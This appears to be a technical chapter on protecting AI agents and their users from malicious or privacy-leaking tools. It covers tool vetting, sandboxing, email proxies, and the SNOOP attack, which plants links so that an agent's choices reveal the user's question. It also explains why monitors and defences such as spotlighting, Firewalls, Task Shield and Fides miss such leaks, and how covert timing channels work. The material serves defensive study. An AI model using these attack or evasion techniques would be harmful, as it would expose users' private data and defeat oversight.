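Ravindran and Deochake's system, ToolGuardian, collects four kinds of evidence about a tool before an operator installs it. It starts with the tool's description. It then records the tool's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection. Next, it runs the tool with mock services and notes the effects. Finally, it analyses the source code, which can reveal branches that the test runs never reached.

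ToolGuardian turns the evidence into facts and applies fixed rules to them. For example, a rule can reject any tool that both runs shell commands and uses the network. Other rules compare a tool's description with its behaviour, so a PDF converter looks suspicious if it contacts a server and its description doesn't include that.

Ravindran and Deochake tested the rules on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. They made the malicious tools by hiding attacks in real tools without changing the descriptions. Each row of the table adds one kind of evidence to the kinds used in the rows above it. "Restricted" means that ToolGuardian admitted the tool but limited its use.

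| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Malicious tools restricted | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| + operating-system requests | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| + test runs with mock services | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| + source code | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The third row has the highest accuracy, 88%, if a restricted tool counts as admitted. But the two malicious tools that ToolGuardian failed to reject got the same verdict as all eight harmless ones, so an operator couldn't use the verdict to tell them apart. Adding the source code helped ToolGuardian catch one more malicious tool, but also led it to reject two harmless ones, including a terminal controller, which must run other programs to work. These figures are rough because each group had only eight tools, and the paper doesn't identify the malicious tools that ToolGuardian missed.

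An email package that adds a hidden recipient would be hard to detect. A record of its network connections would show the email provider's address, as it would for a legitimate package. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that such a record may not distinguish ordinary use of a service from theft. A test run with a mock email service would capture the extra recipient, but somebody would have to write a rule that looks for one. An attacker could also add the recipient only after the hundredth message, in which case only the source code would reveal it.

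### Tracing private data through the code

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, searched the source code of 10,655 MCP servers for paths along which private data could escape. Their program, MCPPrivacyDetector, converts code in five programming languages into a common searchable form. It then looks for sensitive values, such as passwords in the code or variables named `api_key`, and for places where data becomes visible to others, such as log files, web requests and the results that a tool returns. A filter removes lookalikes such as `tokens_used`, which only counts units of text. Finally, the program checks whether a sensitive value can reach one of the visible places through assignments, function calls and stored objects.

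A tool's return value can leak data because the application passes it to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. If the tool crashes with a password in its error message, the password can leave the machine even though the tool made no network request.

MCPPrivacyDetector flagged 1,317 servers, or 12.4%. Yan and colleagues examined 200 of these by hand and confirmed a leak in 192. They also report no missed leaks, but they checked only flagged servers, so the study doesn't measure how many leaks the program missed in the other 9,338.

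Most of what it found was carelessness. In 1,110 servers, the code printed or logged something that looked like a password or key. Only 10 servers matched the rule for private data that reaches a web request, and 43 matched the rule for private data that reaches a tool's result. Some of those matches may be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a server puts `BRAVE_API_KEY` in the header of a web request, which is how a program normally identifies itself to a service like Brave's search engine.

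This method is useful for finding bugs, such as keys written to a log, where any malicious tool that can read the file could steal them. It is much weaker against deliberate theft, because its rules depend heavily on variable names, which the thief chooses. Tracing where data goes also doesn't distinguish an honest email package from one that copies messages to the package's author, because the honest package also sends the customer's address and message to an outside service.

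### Fixing the version

An inspection covers only the version inspected, so the shop should install that exact version, record a cryptographic fingerprint of its files, and refuse any update until someone has compared it with the old code. It needs to do the same for the other packages that `send_email` depends on, and to stop the package from downloading new code while it runs.

Pinning the version would have protected a shop that had chosen postmark-mcp 1.0.15, the last clean release, but a shop that first installed the package a day later would have pinned a malicious version. Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review updates regularly.

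### Sandboxes and egress control

If the shop can't be sure the code isn't malicious, it can limit what the code can do. It could run `send_email` in a sandbox with its own program files and an empty temporary folder, but no access to the agent's memory, the order database or the shared `.env` file, and delete the folder after each call. This prevents the package from stealing other customers' data or leaving a copy of a message for another tool to collect.

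Egress control limits the network addresses that a program may contact. The shop could allow `send_email` to contact only its email provider. This would stop most of the MalTool programs described earlier that send their arguments to an attacker's server.

A mediator at this level can also postpone a decision instead of allowing or blocking an action immediately. *Kairos* describes one that holds outgoing requests at the edge of the sandbox. If the agent doesn't need the real answer yet, it receives a stand-in result and continues working. File changes go into a separate copy, and the monitor can later apply or discard them. The shop could hold a suspicious email this way while an employee looks at it.

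None of this stops the hidden recipient from getting a copy unless something examines the email itself, because the copy leaves through the email provider, which the egress rule has to allow. A package could also carry its author's own key for the same provider and send a second email from the author's account. That email would still go to an allowed network address, and the shop's delivery log would not show it.

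| Measure | Effect on a hidden recipient |
|---|---|
| Checking the tool call | None, because the call names only the customer |
| Inspecting the code | Finds the recipient if a person or rule looks for it |
| Fixing the version | Helps only if the chosen version is clean |
| Sandbox | None, because the package needs the message |
| Egress control | None, because the provider's address is allowed |
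| Checking the outgoing email | Blocks the copy if the check covers every field |
| Recipient list at the provider | Blocks the copy if the package cannot change the list |

### Checking the outgoing email

To check the email, the shop needs a small program of its own, a proxy, between the package and the provider. The proxy receives two things, the tool call that the mediator approved and the request that the package produced:

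```
approved call:     to  = customer
outgoing request:  To  = customer
                   Bcc = package author
```

The proxy compares every address in the To, Cc and Bcc fields with those in the approved call. The package author's address isn't in the approved call, so the proxy rejects the request. The proxy must also check the reply address, because the package could otherwise have customers' replies sent to its author.

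The proxy should also compare the text, because the package's author could order from the shop to become a legitimate recipient, and the package could then hide another customer's details in his confirmation email. Each approved call should produce exactly one email with the approved text, apart from a standard header and footer.

The proxy has to read the request, which is normally encrypted between the package and the provider. The simplest arrangement is for the package to send its request unencrypted to the proxy inside the machine. The proxy then adds the shop's key, encrypts the request and sends it to the provider. The package never holds the key, and the proxy can reject any other key the package tries to use. However, the proxy can now read every email. *ToolMinimize* counts traffic-decrypting proxies among the parties that can collect private data from tool calls, so the shop should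 run this one itself and avoid storing the messages.

The email provider could apply the same rule. The shop would register each permitted recipient through a separate login, and the provider would refuse any message with an address outside the list. This works only if the package can't alter the list and the provider also rejects messages the package sends from its author's account. For a tool this simple, though, the easiest solution is probably for the shop to write the email request itself and not use the package.

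### Tools on somebody else's servers

The shop can't sandbox the courier's computers. It could inspect any source code the courier published, but it couldn't confirm that the courier runs that code.

The shop can run some tools on its own machines, which is called self-hosting. If a PDF converter or a translation model runs in a sandbox with no network connection, nobody outside receives the documents. Self-hosting is the strongest remedy where it is possible, but it doesn't work for parcel tracking, because only the courier knows where the parcel is.

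The remaining safeguards are contracts and audits. A contract can forbid profiling, limit how long the courier keeps the requests, and extend the same terms to its subcontractors. It should also cover combining data from several services, because the courier and the email provider might each hold harmless fragments about a customer that together reveal a good deal. *ToolMinimize* lists this threat separately from the misuse of data by a single operator.

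An audit can check whether the courier deletes its logs on time and who has access to them, but it covers only what the auditor saw. The shop can also invent a customer with an email address that it gives only to the courier. If advertising arrives at that address, somebody has misused or lost the data. The shop learns very little if none arrives, because a company can analyse data without contacting the people concerned.

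### What the pattern of calls reveals

Suppose the shop's agent uses an outside library of repair advice. The library has eight public articles about kettle faults, such as a cracked body, a leaking lid or a faulty switch. When a customer describes a problem, the agent requests the matching article. The request contains only an article number, but from it the library's operator learns what is wrong with the customer's kettle.

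We can measure how much the operator learns. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the eight articles are equally likely, the operator would have needed three such questions to find the right one, so the request reveals

log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits.

A request reveals less on average if some problems are more common than others. With probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>8</sub>, the average is −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* bits. If half of all complaints concern cracks and the rest are split equally among the other seven problems, the average is 2.4 bits.

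The number of calls can reveal just as much. Suppose a customer complains about one to eight parcels, with each number equally likely, and the agent makes one lookup per parcel. The courier learns three bits by counting the lookups, even if they all contain the same text.

Timing can leak information in the same way. Suppose the agent makes one call when the conversation starts and another when it has identified the problem. If there are eight types of problem, and each takes a different number of minutes to identify, from one to eight, the gap between the calls reveals the type. In practice, customers type at different speeds, so the gap would reveal fewer than three bits.

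These are side channels, which many defences leave out. Ravindran and Deochake explicitly exclude them, as does ROPE. How much they matter depends on the attacker and the task. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the records of tool calls that agents had made for 1,000 invented users, but not the conversations. The models inferred users' attributes correctly in 26.25% of attempts, a modest gain over the 17.97% they achieved by guessing from general knowledge. Most of the evidence came from the contents of the calls and results. Linking several sessions made the profiles more revealing.

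*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) showed that an observer who can't read the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent can still infer from its patterns which agent it is, what the agent is doing and the user's broad type of occupation.

### Reading an agent's mind from its links

An attacker can learn much more by choosing the options that the agent sees. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that search the web. The attacker runs a website and plants a link to it on ordinary pages, with wording such as "For additional references, see". An agent that follows the link finds a page offering references on several subjects, and it opens the one that suits its task. Each reference has its own address on the attacker's server, so the attacker can see which one the agent opens. The next page offers narrower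 choices.

In the paper's example, a user asks why influenza can be more deadly than COVID-19 among children. The agent first chooses "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", then "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis". The attacker learns from these choices what the agent is researching, although the agent never sends any of the user's words.

Liang and colleagues first compared six signals that such a page could use. In each test, the attacker tried to find out which of four subjects the agent needed, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last two columns are percentages.

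| What the attacker observes | Theoretical maximum | Tests that produced a signal | Correct answers when there was a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which link the agent opens | 2 bits | 98.7 | 93.8 |
| Whether the agent opens an item, over two rounds | 1 bit per round | 95.8 | 89.6 |
| Number of requests | 2 bits | 90.2 | 73.5 |
| Order of three requests | 2.6 bits | 94.1 | 67.9 |
| Delay before a request | 2 bits | 87.3 | 58.6 |
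| Amount of data requested | 2 bits | 41.5 | 62.4 |

The choice of link was the most reliable signal and needed only one request. Counts are less reliable when software stores a page and doesn't request it again, and delays vary with the network. All the tests used the influenza task, so the weaker signals might rank differently in other tasks.

Offering more choices at once made the attack less reliable. With 16 links instead of four, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 50%, or to 13% when the subjects overlapped. The full attack, SNOOP, therefore uses a series of small questions. It starts with broad fields such as health or finance and builds a tree of narrower subjects as the agent chooses. If the agent ignores a page, SNOOP repeats the question, returns to a broader one, or resumes another part of the user's task. It stores its progress between visits. At the end, a language model reconstructs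 the user's question from the chosen path.

The main experiment tested each of four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, separately with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents worked on 500 StackExchange questions and 378 conversation turns with 26 invented users. Liang and colleagues scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if the attacker misses true items or adds false ones.

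SNOOP scored 0.89 for the main concepts in the StackExchange questions, 0.79 for those in the conversations, and 0.80 for facts about the users, such as their location or interests. About a quarter of the facts it inferred were wrong. It needed around six pages of choices per question.

These scores exclude the cases in which the attacker got no usable path, which were 6% of the StackExchange questions and 17% of the conversation turns. Liang and colleagues also ran some tests on Codex with GPT-5.5 in which a missing path counted as zero, and SNOOP still scored 0.81 and 0.80 on the concepts. When they replaced the agent's choices with random ones, the scores fell to 0.10 and 0.09, so the information came from the choices and not from lucky guesses by the model that reconstructed the questions.

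The attacker had the large advantage of knowing which pages agents were likely to visit. Liang and colleagues ran the agents on a stored copy of part of the web and planted the link on 2,600 pages that agents had opened early in trial runs. A real attacker would have to get links onto pages without knowing which ones an agent will visit, so far fewer agents would reach the attacker's website. An outside tool that the agent already uses doesn't have to draw the agent to a website. The repair library, for example, could offer a menu of articles with every answer and record which one the agent picked.

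#### Why the defences failed

Liang and colleagues tested four existing defences. None reduced any of the three F1 scores by more than 0.03, though some agents followed the planted links slightly less often.

Spotlighting marks web text as untrusted so that the model won't obey instructions in it, but SNOOP's page needs no instructions, only useful links. Firewalls filters suspicious text from tool results and unnecessary private data from outgoing requests, but SNOOP's links contain neither. Task Shield checks whether each action helps with the user's task, and opening a relevant reference does help.

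The fourth, Fides, tracks confidential data with labels similar to reader labels. In this test, it marked the user's question and private context as confidential and checked outgoing actions against the labels. Since the agents could still open the links, the setup evidently didn't label the choice of link as confidential. A stricter setup that blocked every link the agent chose because of the user's question would close the channel, but it would also make web research nearly impossible. The result therefore reflects a practical choice about what to label more than a flaw in tracking data with labels.

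### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists faced these difficulties long before AI agents existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program written by somebody else. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, but there is generally no sign when it leaks the data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

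He listed ways the program could send data to its owner. It could remember the data until the owner next called it, write it into a file, or send a message. It could also encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It could even send data just by opening and closing a file it was allowed to read. On some systems, nobody can write to a file while another program has it open for reading, so the owner can test whether the file is open and treat "open" as 1 and "closed" as 0. Finally, the program could alternate between heavy and light use of the processor while another program measured how fast the machine was running.

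Lampson called a channel covert if it wasn't intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine. The email package has a covert channel even when the proxy checks every recipient and every word. Suppose the package's author is also a customer of the shop and receives its emails. If the package delays each email by a whole number of seconds from one to eight, and he can measure the delays accurately, each email gives him three bits. A random 16-digit number contains about 53 bits, so 18 emails could carry it.

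His first remedy is a program that can't remember anything between calls. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be safest, but he considered this impractical, and an email package couldn't work under such a rule. The alternative is masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into each remaining channel. The proxy masks the recipients and the text. To mask the timing, it would also have to hold each email and send it at a time the shop chose in advance.

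### Noninterference

Lampson's list is complete only if somebody has thought of every channel. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave a general definition of noninterference that doesn't mention channels. SRI, where they worked, says one domain is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does "can influence subsequent outputs seen by the other domain".

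To state this precisely, let *w* be any sequence of commands by the users of a system, and let *w* − *G* be the same sequence without the commands of a group *G*. Write *out<sub>u</sub>*(*w*) for what user *u* sees after *w*. The group *G* does not interfere with *u* if

*out<sub>u</sub>*(*w*) = *out<sub>u</sub>*(*w* − *G*) for every sequence *w*.

The definition can also apply to particular commands. In our shop, we could remove only the messages in which customers describe a problem. If the repair library receives exactly the same requests with and without those messages, no information about the problems reaches it. If a message about a crack causes a request for the article on cracks, the requests differ and the system does not meet the definition.

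The definition covers choices, counts and any other behaviour included in *out<sub>u</sub>*, but not behaviour left out of the model. If *out<sub>u</sub>* lists the requests but not their times, a system can satisfy the definition and still leak information through timing. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude what someone can deduce from information they are allowed to have, so the definition doesn't prevent a courier from combining permitted lookups into a profile.

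### What a monitor watching one run can enforce

A mediator can observe only what the agent does in the present conversation, not what it would have done if the customer had complained about something else. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what this limit means for any mechanism that watches a program run and stops it when it is about to break a policy.

Such a monitor has to judge each run by itself. A policy that it can enforce must therefore have the form

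*S* is secure if and only if *ok*(σ) for every run σ in *S*,

where *S* is the set of all runs that a system can produce and *ok* is a test on a single run. The monitor also can't see the future. It must be able to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, and once a run is bad, nothing that happens later can make it good again. Policies that meet these conditions are known as safety properties, and they state that some bad thing never happens. "No refund goes to a card other than the one that paid" is an example. "Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" is not, since a monitor can stop a wrong payment but can't know that a missing one will never arrive.

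Noninterference fails the first condition. Suppose that customers complain about either a crack or a leak, and that the agent requests article A or article B. Four runs are conceivable:

| Run | Complaint | Article requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crack | A |
| 2 | Crack | B |
| 3 | Leak | A |
| 4 | Leak | B |

One agent chooses the article by tossing a coin, so all four runs can happen. The library learns nothing about the complaint from a request for article A, because that request is equally likely after either complaint. A second agent always requests A for a crack and B for a leak, so only runs 1 and 4 can happen, and the library can infer from a request for A that the complaint was about a crack.

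In run 1, the complaint and the request are the same for both agents, so a monitor can't allow the run for the first agent and block it for the second. Neither of the second agent's runs is forbidden in itself, since the first agent produces both and is secure. The second agent leaks because it never produces runs 2 and 3, and no monitor can detect their absence by watching what happens.

Later research has refined Schneider's result without removing this obstacle. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which develops a theory of run-time checks for agents, recounts that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can hold back an action and release it later. *Kairos* uses this ability, but it still checks one run at a time. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguished actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. The shop's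 mediator can prevent a tool call, but it can only observe the passage of time.

#### Stricter rules and their cost

A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example is a policy that forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every message in the second. This policy is a safety property, and it keeps the file's contents from leaking through messages, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

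For the shop, the equivalent would be to block all requests to the repair library once the agent has read the complaint. This would keep any information from reaching the library, but it would also stop the agent from getting the article it needed. Reader labels are less drastic because they follow particular values instead of blocking everything. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), which applies this theory to language-model agents, concludes that tracking labelled data through a single run can safely cover direct flows to an output, with some false alarms. A monitor would generally have to compare several runs to enforce policies about what a disclosure reveals through the agent's choices. None of the systems surveyed in the paper can do this.

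The shop could in principle run the agent a second time with an invented complaint and see whether it made the same calls, but a difference wouldn't prove a leak. A language model may choose differently even when nothing has changed, and if the agent is doing its job, its requests ought to depend on the complaint.

### Fixed schedules, batches and decoys

A monitor can't detect these leaks exactly, so it is more promising to make the calls independent of the private data. The shop could download all eight kettle articles every night and let the agent read its own copies. The library would receive the same eight requests whatever customers had complained about, so the leak would fall from three bits to zero. This takes some storage, and the advice may be a day old.

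The same approach works for parcels. A program could look up every open order once an hour, in a fixed order, and store the answers for the agent. The courier would then learn nothing about who had complained, how many people had, or when. With 500 open orders, the program would make 12,000 lookups a day, perhaps many times more than the agent would, and a customer might hear about a delivery up to an hour after it happened. The agent must not make an extra lookup for an impatient customer, because it would stand out from the schedule.

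Batching lookups uses fewer resources. The shop collects them for fifteen minutes and sends them together in random order, which hides the exact time of each complaint and the order in which complaints arrived. The batch size still reveals how busy the support desk is. To hide that too, the shop can fill each batch to a fixed size with lookups for orders nobody has asked about. Real requests that don't fit must wait for the next batch.

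Decoys also help when the agent can't download everything. If it requests four of the eight articles, the right one and three others chosen at random, the operator can only narrow the problem down to four, and learns one bit instead of three. But choosing new random decoys for each request would reveal the right article over time. If the same customer returned five times with the same fault, the right article would appear in all five requests, while a given wrong one would do so less than 2% of the time. Dividing the articles into two permanent groups of four, and always requesting the whole group that contains the right article, avoids this because repeated requests for the same fault are identical.

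Liang and colleagues used these methods to build Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval, a defence for agents that search the web. It first downloads every page linked from the page the agent is reading, regardless of the user's question. The agent then chooses among the stored copies, so outside websites cannot observe its choices. When the agent needs more pages, the software requests them in batches mixed with randomly chosen ones.

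With this defence, SNOOP's score fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for the StackExchange questions and from 0.80 to 0.39 for facts about users. The attacker still recovered nearly all the right concepts in the StackExchange questions, but with so many wrong ones that only 29% of the total were correct, down from 87%. The agents downloaded more than four times as many pages, and the models' running time rose by about 30%. Some information probably still leaks, since an attacker who guessed from general knowledge alone scored only 0.13 in the tests on Codex. Someone who watched the same user for weeks might also notice which subjects kept recurring among the decoys.

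Lampson expected full masking to take a lot of resources, so he suggested the less demanding option of accepting some leakage but limiting its rate. If the agent makes at most one request an hour, at a fixed time and with eight possible contents, nobody can learn more than three bits an hour. Whether that is acceptable depends on the secret. At this rate, copying a one-megabyte customer file would take more than 300 years, but a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether a customer is pregnant, needs only one bit.
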